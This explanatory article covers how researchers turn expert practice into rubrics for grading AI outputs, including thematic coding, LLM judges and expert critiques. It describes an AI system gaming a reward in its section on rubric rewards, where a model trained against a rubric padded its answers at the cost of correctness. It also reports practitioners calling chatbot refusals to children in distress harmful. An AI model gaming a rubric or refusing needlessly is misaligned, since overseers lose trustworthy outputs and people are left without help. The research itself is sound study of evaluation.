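# Deriving evaluation criteria for AI outputs from expert practice

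## What does it mean to derive criteria from expert practice?

People ask AI systems for medical advice, legal analysis, lesson plans and business strategy. Requests like these have no single right answer, so anyone evaluating the answers must first define what a good one looks like. One way is to study people who do the work for a living. Researchers collect what nurses, lawyers or teachers write, what they say about AI answers and how they grade them, then turn this into a list of qualities that a person or a program can check. The methods come mostly from the social sciences and educational testing. Their use on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is only a few years old.

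In an invented example, a patient writes to a clinic through its website: "I started the new blood pressure medicine last week and I have felt dizzy ever since. Is this something to worry about?"

A nurse writes back: "I'm sorry you've been feeling dizzy. Does it happen when you stand up, or also when you're sitting or lying down? Are you taking one tablet a day, and have you missed or doubled any doses? Please measure your blood pressure tonight and tomorrow morning and send me both readings, so the doctor can decide whether to change the dose. If you faint, or have chest pain or trouble breathing, call emergency services right away."

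The nurse uses one sentence each to offer sympathy, ask about the symptoms, ask about the doses, set a next step, and name the warning signs that need urgent care.

### Why an answer key does not work

The nurse's reply cannot serve as an answer key, because another competent nurse would have written something else. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much such replies differ by collecting three clinicians' replies to each of 40 patient messages and treating one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The draft would have saved the second clinician only about 24% of the editing. The clinicians were much closer on the kinds of things to say, with a match of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.24 for the content. Some of that gap is to be expected, since two replies will match more often on a few broad labels than on particular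 facts and instructions. But the gap is also the reason to look for criteria, because two nurses who would never write the same reply may still agree that it should ask about symptoms.

Older automatic measures avoid the problem by comparing texts. The two best known, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. In the dizziness case, a reply that copied the nurse's but ended "there is no need to call emergency services" would score well because it shares nearly all the nurse's words, yet it could kill the patient.

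Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025), in *MORQA*, compared such measures with experts' ratings of answers to medical questions. On three English datasets, the version of ROUGE that counts single words had an average correlation with the ratings of between 0.06 and 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. They also took one doctor's answers about wound care and scored them against two other doctors' answers. The BLEU score was 0.05 out of 1, although the doctors found 97.5% of one another's answers acceptable. Answers from the model GPT-4o got a slightly higher BLEU score, 0.06, and a lower expert score, 0.86. (GPT-4o had three reference answers to match and the doctor only two, which probably helped it.)

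Word overlap sometimes tracks human judgment. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7 with human grades. The sample was only 45 solutions, and shared wording may go along with quality there because German legal solutions follow a fixed form of argument. On several thousand model answers about legal principles, the correlation with an automatic grader's scores fell to 0.13 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports overlap scores for 737 free-text answers. It treats them as supporting signals because they measure resemblance to the reference, not legal validity, and that seems the right use for them.

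### The basic terms

A criterion is one stated quality that an output should have or avoid, such as "finds out how the patient is taking the medicine". A rubric is a set of criteria with instructions, and often points, for scoring an output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds that the criteria should be in plain words, be clearly related to one another, not overlap, and allow another grader to reach the same verdict.

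"Good bedside manner" is a criterion, but two graders could disagree about whether a response shows it. A rubric item is a criterion worded so that a grader can mark it met or not met, usually with points attached, such as "Tells the patient which symptoms need emergency care, 5 points". Writing such items takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models.

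An expert-written response, such as the nurse's reply above, is a practitioner's answer to the same request the AI receives, written either in ordinary work or for the study.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output against given criteria. Teams use LLM judges because experts are slow and expensive. The quality of the judges' grading varies a lot. Across thirteen studies in the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judges' and experts' scores ran from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Expert material can improve the grading greatly. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges grade the reasoning behind answers to 500 medical questions. The judges' scores correlated with the experts' at 0.01 to 0.27 without any reference, and at 0.68 to 0.87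 when the judges had reasoning steps that medical experts had written for each question.

### Four kinds of expert material

Criteria can start from what experts write. Seegmiller and colleagues analysed clinicians' replies to patient messages, held workshops with 13 doctors and nurses, and identified eight themes, including empathy, questions about symptoms, questions about medicines, and contingency planning (what to do if things get worse). Written work shows what practitioners do, including habits they might never think to mention in an interview, but it does not show why they left something out. Some clinicians told the researchers that a backup plan can burden a patient more than it helps, but a reply without one looks the same whether the clinician left it out for that reason or for lack of time.

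Researchers can also record what experts say about AI outputs. For *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), specialists saw three model answers to a question, for instance about corporate strategy, chose the one they preferred on three dimensions, and wrote down strengths and possible improvements. Such comments include reasons, and they identify faults that never appear in expert-written responses because a human professional would not make them. However, the comments are limited by the answers shown. For example, if none of the three answers to a patient includes a question, the expert may not notice the omission.

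A third source of criteria is agreement among a group of experts, reached in a workshop or through rounds of questionnaires. The group has to settle on wording and produces a list that more than one person will defend. However, the list may reflect the views of the most senior member or be worded vaguely enough for everyone to accept, and agreement among experts doesn't prove that they are right.

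Experts can also score outputs. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five specialists, each with at least 15 years' experience, scored five models' answers to questions about bone stress injuries without knowing which model had written which answer. Scores let researchers rank models and check whether graders agree, but a 3 out of 5 does not show what the grader found lacking. The criteria behind expert scores also may not come from experts' practice, as this panel scored dimensions that the researchers had adapted from a published framework.

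### From material to grades

The full sequence, applied to the dizziness case, looks like this:

1. Researchers collect material, say 300 nurses' replies to messages about side effects.
2. They code it, which means attaching a short label to each passage ("asks about missed doses"), and group related labels into themes ("questions before advice").
3. They draft criteria from the themes: "The reply should find out how the patient is taking the medicine."
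4. Experts review the draft and strike out, reword or add criteria.
5. Researchers word each criterion as a rubric item: "Asks whether the patient has missed or doubled a dose."
6. Several graders mark the same replies separately, and the researchers check how far they agree, usually with a statistic that allows for chance.
7. Human graders or an LLM judge mark the outputs under test.

Real projects depart from this order. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Although 18 teaching experts had produced more than 130 written dialogues with a simulated instructor, the developers drafted their first criteria from online lists of "best practices" and found the result generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops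 with two experts in each. The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but they could not immediately see how a new wording changed the LLM judge's scores, and their edits stayed small. When the team asked experts to grade whole conversations, the work proved too tedious and the developers took it over. One developer guessed that expert input could raise the criteria from six out of ten to nine, but the workshops as they ran give only modest support for that estimate.

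### Criteria from other places

The main alternative to asking experts is to read what other researchers have measured. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and sorted their measures into 17 dimensions under five principles, called QUEST. Most of the definitions were adapted from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. A framework like this is quick to adopt and makes studies easier to compare, but it leaves out whatever the earlier studies overlooked.

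Degachi, Dhar and colleagues (2025) took the other approach in *Towards a Domain Expert Evaluation Framework for Conversational Search in Healthcare*. They interviewed eleven health professionals in the Netherlands, let them try a prototype, assigned 606 codes to the material and derived seven criteria. They considered three of these understudied: empathy, trustworthiness and context-seeking, which means drawing more information out of the person through two-way conversation. QUEST includes empathy and trust but has no separate dimension for context-seeking. Context-seeking matters for patients like the dizzy one, and a grader using QUEST alone could give high marks to a reply that asked that patient nothing. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medicines in 30%. The models they tested did so in 2% and 5% when given only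 minimal instructions.

Language models can write criteria too. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, gave the same nutrition and mathematics teaching requests to ten experts, ten lay users and five models, and asked each for criteria. On breakfast cereals, a dietitian required less than 20% of the recommended daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and for protein. One model's criterion was that the explanation include a detailed assessment of added sugars, which mostly restates the request. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and got only minimal instructions, so the gap between models and experts may well be smaller now. The experts' criteria also had a weakness. Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians, unlike the lay users, wrote no criteria about layout or about whether a reader could understand the answer.

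### Safety tests and training rewards

Much of the interest in these methods comes from AI safety. Developers and outside evaluators use rubrics to judge whether a model can safely give medical or legal advice. If the rubric for the dizziness message has no item about warning signs, a model passes even if it never mentions fainting or chest pain.

Researchers increasingly use the same rubrics to train models as well. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards the kinds of answer that received higher rewards. In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by checking the final result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends this to open-ended requests, where a grader marks the answer on each criterion and the weighted marks are combined into the reward. The mathematics case is then a rubric with a single criterion, "matches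 the correct answer". Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, build such rewards with guidance from subject-matter experts.

When a rubric is used as a training reward, a gap in it changes how the model behaves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical prompts, with a capable LLM marking the rubric items. Three leading models then compared the trained version with the original. They chose the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but their scores on a seven-point scale fell by 0.85 points for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

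The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding content an answer included, and under 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content, though the evidence for this is only correlational. The experiment is not a direct test of expert-derived criteria, because all the judges were models and the rubrics came from an automated generator. But in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the items, 76% of the weight also goes to rewarding included content. Criteria drawn from good expert work may be especially likely to favour inclusion in this way. For example, the nurse's reply to the dizzy patient yields five things to include but doesn't show what a model might wrongly add.

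## How are expert-written responses coded into quality criteria?

To turn three hundred nurses' replies into a list of criteria, someone has to work out what the replies have in common. Researchers often do this with thematic analysis, which *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) defines as a method for identifying, analysing and reporting patterns in data. Psychologists mostly use it on interviews, but it works on any text, including replies to patients.

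### Thematic analysis step by step

Braun and Clarke set out six phases: read the material, code it, group the codes into themes, review the themes, define and name them, and write up the analysis. They expect analysts to move back and forth between phases, since they often return to the codes when a theme isn't coherent.

Analysts should read every response at least once before coding any. Otherwise the labels they invent for the first few will shape how they see the rest.

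They also have to choose a unit, meaning how much text one code covers. A whole reply is usually too long, because most replies do several things, and a single word is too short. A sentence is a reasonable unit for written messages. In a conversation, the unit may be everything one person says before the other speaks.

The table below is a rough sentence-by-sentence coding of the nurse's reply to the dizzy patient. The themes in the last column are the ones Seegmiller and colleagues developed for clinicians' messages.

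| Sentence | Code | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you've been feeling dizzy." | Acknowledges the symptom | Empathy |
| "Does it happen when you stand up, or also when you're sitting or lying down?" | Asks when the symptom occurs | Symptom questions |
| "Are you taking one tablet a day, and have you missed or doubled any doses?" | Asks about doses taken | Medication questions |
| "Please measure your blood pressure tonight and tomorrow morning and send me both readings, so the doctor can decide whether to change the dose." | Requests home readings; explains who will act on them | Medical planning; care coordination |
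| "If you faint, or have chest pain or trouble breathing, call emergency services right away." | Names warning signs and what to do | Contingency planning |

Coding even five sentences raises problems. The request for blood pressure readings serves two purposes, so a coder must give it two labels, split it, or leave one purpose uncoded.

The question about standing up is harder to code. Braun and Clarke distinguish semantic coding, which stays with the explicit meaning of a passage, from latent coding, which looks for underlying ideas. The nurse explicitly asks when the dizziness happens, but is probably checking whether the medicine makes the patient's blood pressure drop on standing. Semantic coding could lead to the criterion "asks when the symptom occurs", which a model could satisfy by asking whether the dizziness is worse on weekdays. That question would not satisfy a criterion based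 on latent coding, such as "asks a question that helps separate the likely causes".

Grammar can also mislead a coder. "Could you try standing up more slowly?" is phrased as a question but gives advice. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study of psychotherapy, deals with this by coding the function of a therapist's words. It codes a question that tests a client's rigid belief as a challenge, not only as an inquiry.

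After coding, analysts group the codes. For example, "asks about doses taken", "asks about other medicines" and "asks when the patient takes the tablet" could all go under medication questions. Braun and Clarke, in *Everything changes… well some things do*, call this kind of group a topic summary because its passages share a subject. They contrast it with a theme built on a shared idea, which here might be "find out what the patient is actually doing before changing the treatment". Topic summaries are easier to count and turn into rubric items. Themes built on a shared idea preserve more of the reason for the behaviour, and a grader needs that reason when a reply does something the codebook doesn't cover.

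Analysts then reread all the passages under each theme to check that they belong together, and reread the whole set to check that the themes fit it. Themes should also be distinct, but this is not always possible. In an example from Seegmiller and colleagues, asking whether a patient has had diarrhoea while taking amoxicillin is a question about both a symptom and a medicine.

The analyst defines a theme by stating what belongs in it and what doesn't. If that takes more than a couple of sentences, Braun and Clarke advise more work on the theme. They suggest stopping once further changes add nothing substantial.

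Braun and Clarke object to saying that themes "emerged" from the data, because the phrase hides the analyst's choices. They later renamed the third phase from "searching for themes" to "generating initial themes" for a similar reason. Another competent team could therefore read the same replies and produce a different list of criteria for grading AI systems. To check for this, some researchers have two people code the replies separately and compute a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, though others dispute that this is the right check.

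### Starting from the replies or from a theory

An analyst can create labels while reading the responses (bottom-up, or inductive, coding) or take them from earlier research (top-down, or theoretical, coding). Braun and Clarke accept both approaches and note that nobody codes without any preconceptions.

Baldo and colleagues worked mostly top-down, starting from the MULTI-60, an inventory of 60 descriptions of therapist behaviour drawn from several schools of therapy. With licensed psychologists, they reduced it to ten "moves", such as inquiry, interpretation, challenge and action planning. Five psychologists who had not designed the scheme then labelled every therapist turn in 19 transcripts of human therapy and in a set of model-generated conversations. The researchers used a classifier built on the same scheme to compare human therapists with three recent models, and found that the models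 asked far more questions. Because the labels come from an inventory, they build on earlier work and mean the same thing across schools of therapy. A bottom-up study of the same transcripts might have produced labels that fit only those transcripts.

When researchers choose the qualities in advance from a theory, they risk leaving out something that practitioners do. *When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) shows this risk in its study of very short replies in counselling. Counsellors often answer with "uh-huh", "I see" or "that sounds difficult", which keeps the client talking. Such replies made up about 4% to 21% of counsellors' turns in three collections of human counselling dialogues, and at most 0.02% in four collections written by models.

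Qi then took moments where a human counsellor had replied this way and had two LLM judges score the replies on existing general criteria: comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. In the Chinese dialogues, the human counsellors averaged 0.46 out of a possible 2.25, while GPT-5.4 averaged 2.23 with replies about 25 times as long. The judges also rated how likely each reply was to interrupt the client, on a scale from 0 to 5. The counsellors scored 0.12 and GPT-5.4 scored 3.62.

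The test is somewhat one-sided because it includes only moments where the counsellor chose to say little. Still, a researcher coding counsellors' replies from the bottom up would soon come across "uh-huh" and have to decide what it was for.

### Coding clinicians' replies to patients

Seegmiller and colleagues combined the two approaches. They had access to 610,000 messages sent through the patient portal of a large US academic hospital between January 2020 and September 2024. From these they assembled about 146,000 pairs, each consisting of a patient-initiated message and a clinician's written reply.

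The researchers began by interviewing two primary care physicians and nine primary care nurses, all of whom regularly answered patients through the portal. The clinicians described their goals when writing. The researchers also showed them example messages and asked what they would want to say, and how the reply would change if some detail of the message changed. That last question is useful because it can reveal both a criterion and when it applies. For example, a nurse might ask about missed doses only when the patient has recently started a medicine. The researchers used the interviews to draft a first set of themes for an ideal reply.

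Then three of the researchers, including a primary care physician, coded real replies. They took a random sample of 100 patient messages, each with a summary of the patient's record and the clinician's reply. They labelled every sentence-length piece of 25 replies with a code, which they called a frame, and grouped the frames into themes. They repeated this with another 25 replies each time, for four rounds in total. Each round tested the themes a little, because new replies might contain something the existing themes didn't cover.

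Two primary care physicians then helped settle the final list of 67 frames in eight themes. For example, the frame "Explanation of test result" belongs to the medical assessment theme. The table above used six of these themes. The other two are medical assessment, which covers explaining a result or a likely cause, and logistics, such as scheduling, billing and clinic rules.

The interviews were needed because real replies show only what clinicians manage to write during a working day. A nurse with forty unread messages may leave out a question they consider essential, so criteria based only on real replies would include the effects of understaffing. Relying only on interviews, however, might produce a list of practices that clinicians intend to follow but don't.

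They kept this distinction when they collected replies for testing models, and built three sets:

- 300 real messages with the replies that 196 clinicians had actually sent.
- 300 real messages with new replies by four paid primary care nurses, who answered as if they had unlimited time.
- 100 semi-synthetic messages, which a model had generated from a few de-identified real ones, with new replies by a primary care physician under the same unlimited-time instruction.

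Finding all eight themes in the unlimited-time replies is only weak evidence that the list is right, because the clinicians wrote those replies after the themes existed, in a form with a separate text box for each theme. The box for contingency planning, for instance, asked for a backup plan "if applicable".

### From themes to a score

The edit-F1 measure counts sentences to gauge how much a clinician would have to change a model's draft.

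Suppose a model drafts this for the dizzy patient: "I'm sorry to hear you're feeling dizzy. Dizziness is a common side effect of blood pressure medicine. It usually passes within a few weeks. Stand up slowly and drink plenty of water. Avoid driving until you feel better. Keep taking the medicine as prescribed. If you faint or have chest pain, call emergency services."

A grader checks each of the nurse's five sentences against the draft, looking for content the nurse would not need to rewrite. The sympathy matches. The warning signs roughly match, although the draft leaves out trouble breathing, so a strict grader might reject that match. If both count, the nurse would have to add the other three sentences and delete the five draft sentences that matched nothing.

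- Precision is the share of the draft that the nurse keeps: 2 / (2 + 5) = 0.29.
- Recall is the share of the nurse's reply that the draft already covers: 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.
- Edit-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.29 × 0.40 / (0.29 + 0.40) = 0.33.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high score by trying to cover everything at great length or by writing one safe sentence.

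Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as the expected reduction in editing, assuming that additions and deletions count equally. The example shows why I would not take that literally.

A nurse would write five sentences from a blank page, but using this draft means writing three and deleting five, which is eight changes. Deleting is quicker than writing, so the draft may still help, but 0.33 is a better measure of overlap than of time saved.

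The theme-level version compares only the kinds of content in the two texts. If the request for blood pressure readings counts as medical planning, the nurse's reply has five themes. The draft has four: empathy, medical assessment, medical planning and contingency planning. They share three, so precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and the score is 0.67, which is high for a draft that asks the patient nothing. The nurse's request for readings and the model's advice to drink water also count as a match, because both are planning.

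Doing this by hand for thousands of drafts was impractical, so the researchers trained two small models to do it. The first finds matching content. It was trained on 450 examples labelled by three of the researchers, and its output agreed with their labels on whether there was a match in 96% of 50 test examples. The second assigns each sentence to one theme and scored 0.82 out of 1 on 50 test sentences. Its score was perfect for symptom questions but only 0.67 for both medication questions and contingency planning. With nine categories and 50 sentences, each theme's score is based on very few cases.

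### What clinicians and models wrote

The gap in symptom questions, 36% for clinicians against 2% for models, is an average over the three sets, and it hides large differences between them:

| Theme | Replies actually sent | Nurses, unlimited time | Physician, unlimited time, semi-synthetic messages | Models, minimal instructions (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 81% | 76% | 99% | 94% |
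| Symptom questions | 5% | 23% | 79% | 2% |
| Medication questions | 2% | 9% | 79% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 38% | 31% | 33% | 89% |
| Medical planning | 27% | 24% | 5% | 82% |
| Logistics | 42% | 51% | 75% | 59% |
| Care coordination | 58% | 67% | 11% | 78% |
| Contingency planning | 3% | 7% | 56% | 18% |

Clinicians asked about symptoms in only 5% of the replies they actually sent, so the models were close to ordinary practice on this point. Most of the gap comes from the physician's replies to the semi-synthetic messages. Clinicians might ask many more questions if they had time, but the sets also differ in who wrote the replies, which messages they answered and whether a form prompted them, and the comparison cannot separate these causes.

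The more robust difference is that the models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts and a plan in 82%, well above the clinicians' rates in every set. Seegmiller and colleagues warn that this could encourage overdiagnosis and overtreatment. The difference also suggests a way to find criteria for what an answer should leave out, which expert replies alone rarely supply. Researchers can code the models' answers with the same codebook and look for themes that appear much more often than in the experts' replies.

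The models in the table are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Describing the eight themes in the prompt raised their rate of symptom questions from 2% to 26%, so their failure to ask was at least partly due to their instructions.

One physician and two nurses answered some of the semi-synthetic messages, and their replies had average edit-F1 scores of 0.24 for content and 0.62 for themes when compared with one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the themes in its prompt, scored 0.26 and 0.64 against the clinicians' replies in the same set. A model that predicts a clinician's reply about as well as a colleague does can improve little on this measure, except by imitating one particular person.

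Agreement between clinicians averaged 0.62 but varied widely by theme. It was 0.80 on empathy and on symptom questions, and only 0.07 on medical planning and 0.06 on contingency planning. The medical planning score is low because F1 doesn't count agreement to leave something out. For 93% of the messages, none of the three clinicians offered a treatment plan, so they agreed almost completely that a portal message was the wrong place for one. On contingency planning they did disagree. For about half the messages, one or two of them included a backup plan and the rest did not.

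### Coding peers' replies about mental health

Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a smaller and more open procedure in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts and their human replies from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, then asked language models to answer the same posts. Most of their analysis used automatic measures of language, but for the qualitative part they took a random sample of 50 posts with the replies from humans and GPT-4-Turbo.

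Two researchers independently coded the first ten posts without a prepared list of codes. They then met, compared their codes, sorted them into groups and agreed on a preliminary set of themes. One of them coded the remaining 40 posts alone and refined the themes while doing so. This is a common way to save time, but the other researcher could influence the themes only through the first ten posts and the discussion.

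In a comparison of human and model responses, people told their own stories, asked follow-up questions and took sides. When asked about the antidepressant Lexapro, one person wrote that it hadn't worked and another that it had. The model gave structured, standardised guidance, listed benefits and side effects evenly, and often recommended a professional.

The people on Reddit were peers, not experts, so their replies are less suitable as a standard than the nurses' replies. But the study also shows a problem that would remain if they had all been psychologists. Coding can establish that human and model replies differ, but not which kind a model should produce. Personal stories may be among the most valuable parts of a human reply, but a criterion that rewarded them would teach a model to invent personal experiences. Similarly, taking sides on a drug because it worked for you may be fine when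 you are one of many people replying in a forum, but bad for a system that answers everyone.

### From what experts do to what an answer should do

Coding expert responses produces themes that describe what experts do, but coding alone can't establish criteria for what an answer should do. Going from "nurses often ask about missed doses" to "the reply should ask about missed doses" requires a further premise, such as that nurses generally have good reasons for what they ask. Researchers use several rules to derive criteria from themes, often without stating them.

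The simplest method is to make something a criterion if enough experts do it. This assumes that common practice is good practice and that experts leave things out because they are unnecessary. If a theme had to appear in at least half of the replies the hospital actually sent, only empathy and care coordination would become criteria. A model could then pass just by being kind to the dizzy patient and promising that someone will be in touch.

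Part of the problem is which messages are counted. Few patients who write to a clinic need a warning about fainting, so the theme will be rare across all messages even if nurses always include it when it matters. It would be fairer to count only replies to messages about new symptoms after a change of medicine. Even then, Braun and Clarke argue that the number of instances does not determine how important a theme is. They give the example of a study of television talk shows in which the key themes each appeared in between two and 22 of the 26 programmes.

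Researchers can instead ask experts to confirm each theme, as Seegmiller and colleagues did through interviews and a final review by two physicians. This lets researchers keep a theme that is rare but vital and drop one that reflects a common bad habit. It assumes that experts can distinguish their considered judgment from their routine, and that the few who are asked represent the others. Contingency planning calls both assumptions into question, because it made the final list of eight even though some of the clinicians doubted its value.

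The unlimited-time question is meant to remove the pressures of the job, on the assumption that lack of time is the main reason experts don't write what they ought to. That seems plausible for questions about symptoms but wrong for length, because the patient's time is still limited, and an expert with unlimited time may add things that a busy colleague rightly leaves out. A counsellor given plenty of time to write an ideal reply would probably not write "uh-huh". The question also doesn't produce agreement among experts. The four nurses who were asked it included a backup plan in 7% of replies and the physician in 56%, although they were answering different messages.

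Researchers can also decline to take this step. Baldo and colleagues state that their work is descriptive and that they do not judge whether the models' way of conducting therapy is good or bad. That position is defensible for a study that only compares, but they also give the models the ten moves as tools and report that this brings the models closer to human therapists. Anyone who uses the method for that purpose is treating the human pattern as a target and needs a reason to think it is the right one.

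Another approach is to start by defining what an adequate response requires. For *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs*, four licensed mental health professionals wrote five codes for a minimally adequate reply to someone at high risk, drawing on their expertise and the literature on crisis communication.

The codes in *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) are requirements from the start, so they don't need to be converted into criteria. Their authority rests on the four authors' judgment and the literature they chose. The same reasoning could justify a criterion that replies to the dizzy patient include warning signs, even though only 3% of the replies actually sent contained any backup plan. A patient who faints after starting a blood pressure medicine may need urgent care, and a reply that doesn't say so could do serious harm.

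## What do experts' critiques of AI outputs add to the criteria?

The model's draft for the dizzy patient in the last section said to keep taking the medicine as prescribed. A nurse who hasn't yet seen a blood pressure reading might object strongly to that advice. But if no nurse in the sample would have given it, a researcher who codes only nurses' replies will miss the problem. Comparing how often models and clinicians give such advice doesn't show whether it is dangerous, useless or welcome. The simplest way to find out is to show experts the answers and ask what is wrong with them.

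### How researchers code a critique

Researchers first choose outputs, which should vary because experts can comment only on what they see. The researchers then ask each expert to comment aloud or in writing and to explain why a fault matters. They split the comments into single judgments, code each one, and group the codes as they would for expert-written responses. They then write criteria that would have caught the faults.

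Suppose a nurse reads the model's draft and says, "The opening is kind, but you can't tell her to keep taking the tablets before anyone has seen a reading, and she may stop reading before she gets to the emergency part."

| Part of the comment | Code | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Kind opening" | Praise for sympathy | Acknowledges the symptom |
| "you can't tell her to carry on with the tablets before anyone has seen a reading" | Advice before facts | Does not advise continuing the medicine before finding out the patient's blood pressure |
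| "she may have stopped reading before she gets to the emergency part" | Urgent content comes late | Puts warning signs before general advice |

The last criterion would wrongly fail the nurse's own reply in the first section, which also ended with the warning signs. That was fine because the patient had little general advice to read first, while the model's draft put four sentences of it before the warning. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by trying each new criterion on expert-written responses and rewording it if good responses fail.

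### Essay graders in 1961

Educational testers studied what lies behind expert judgments long before chatbots existed. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers imposed no grading standard because they wanted to see how the readers' opinions differed without one.

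The readers' grades differed a great deal. Ninety-four percent of the papers received at least seven of the nine possible grades, and none received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in another's (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

The researchers then used factor analysis to look for patterns in the disagreement. The 53 readers form 1,378 pairs, and each pair has a correlation that measures how similarly the two readers graded. Factor analysis uses these correlations to find groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together more than general agreement would predict. The researchers found substantial agreement about the papers' general merit, and five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. The rest of the variation in grades, more than half of the total,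 came from chance or individual taste.

Correlations can show that certain readers form a group, but not what they have in common, so the team used the comments readers had written on the papers to name the five schools: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. The schools did not simply match the readers' professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

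Groups found this way can also arise by chance. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) analysed 20 readers' grades on 38 essays. They found one large general factor and three weak groups, and warned that the groups might be due to chance.

The 1961 result is a reason to record which expert made each critique of an AI answer, because ten complaints about wording may come from ten experts or from two who care about little else.

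### Answers that only look safe

Tests of whether chatbots are safe for children often count a refusal as a safe answer. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 US practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists, what they thought of chatbots' answers to young people in trouble.

The researchers based the young people's messages on documented cases of harm. An LLM-based agent drafted 100 scenarios and the team kept 12, on subjects such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders. For each scenario, they collected real chatbot answers and chose two that differed in features such as length, refusal and whether they recommended human help. Each practitioner saw two or three scenarios. They first described how they would respond to the child, then commented on both answers and judged whether each would leave the child better or worse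 off. Asking for their own response first is a good precaution, because the chatbots' answers can't yet have influenced it.

In interviews that yielded 282 codes, practitioners repeatedly described refusal as harmful, although it would get full marks on a test that rewards refusal. One pointed out that a child who finally asks for help and gets none may conclude that asking is pointless.

Other faults were harder to spot. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A list of gifts contains no forbidden content, but it ignores that an adult is probably abusing the child. Some answers were accurate but might discourage a child from seeking help. One practitioner thought a child who didn't see the relationship as violent would never call a number labelled "national sexual assault". Another answer mentioned school staff's legal duty to report abuse, which could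 frighten a child out of talking to them.

Some of these answers would meet a rubric item such as "gives a relevant helpline". The practitioners objected because they were imagining what the child would do next, and researchers can't get that information by listing what a good reply contains.

The practitioners did not always agree. When a chatbot told a child to speak to their mother, one practitioner thought this could be very dangerous and another endorsed it. Both could be right about different families, so a criterion that rewards or penalises "advises talking to a parent" would be wrong some of the time. The criterion "finds out whether a parent is safe to talk to before suggesting it" would probably suit both practitioners. Several practitioners wanted chatbots to ask more questions for this reason, though some worried about how much children would reveal in reply.

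The study is better evidence of which faults occur than of how common they are. The answers included refusals partly because the researchers looked for variety, and only three to five practitioners on average saw each scenario. The practitioners saw single exchanges rather than long conversations, and they predicted how children would react without any children taking part.

### Errors that experts overlook

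Experts can also miss errors, including errors about their own work. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied scientists' critiques of a system that answers questions about research papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers, and a small open model answered them using passages from the papers. The scientists wrote feedback on each answer and then coded their own feedback, while the system's developer coded all of it.

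This produced 49 different codes. The scientists and the developer shared 20, the scientists alone used 15 and the developer alone used 14. One question was about how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into use. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also saw a chronological error, because the model had missed the main early test, where the team had learned most of its lessons about improving the array.

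The full team sorted the codes into seven categories, such as incorrect answers, incomplete answers and failures to combine information from several papers. They dropped the scientists' code "misleading" because many different errors can mislead a reader. This makes the list tidier but removes a judgment about consequences that someone will need when deciding which errors matter most.

Ten other scientists then each wrote twelve questions about their own papers and commented freely on the answers. Afterwards they went through the same answers with a checklist of 34 questions based on the errors already found.

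In the free comments, all ten scientists reported that the model had misinterpreted a paper, and eight reported that it had missed a paper's main point. Only one reported invented citation details, such as false authors or page numbers, but eight did when they used the checklist. Everyone used the checklist second, so some of the increase could come from reading the answers again. Rereading is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because no other error was reported by more than four scientists at the checklist stage.

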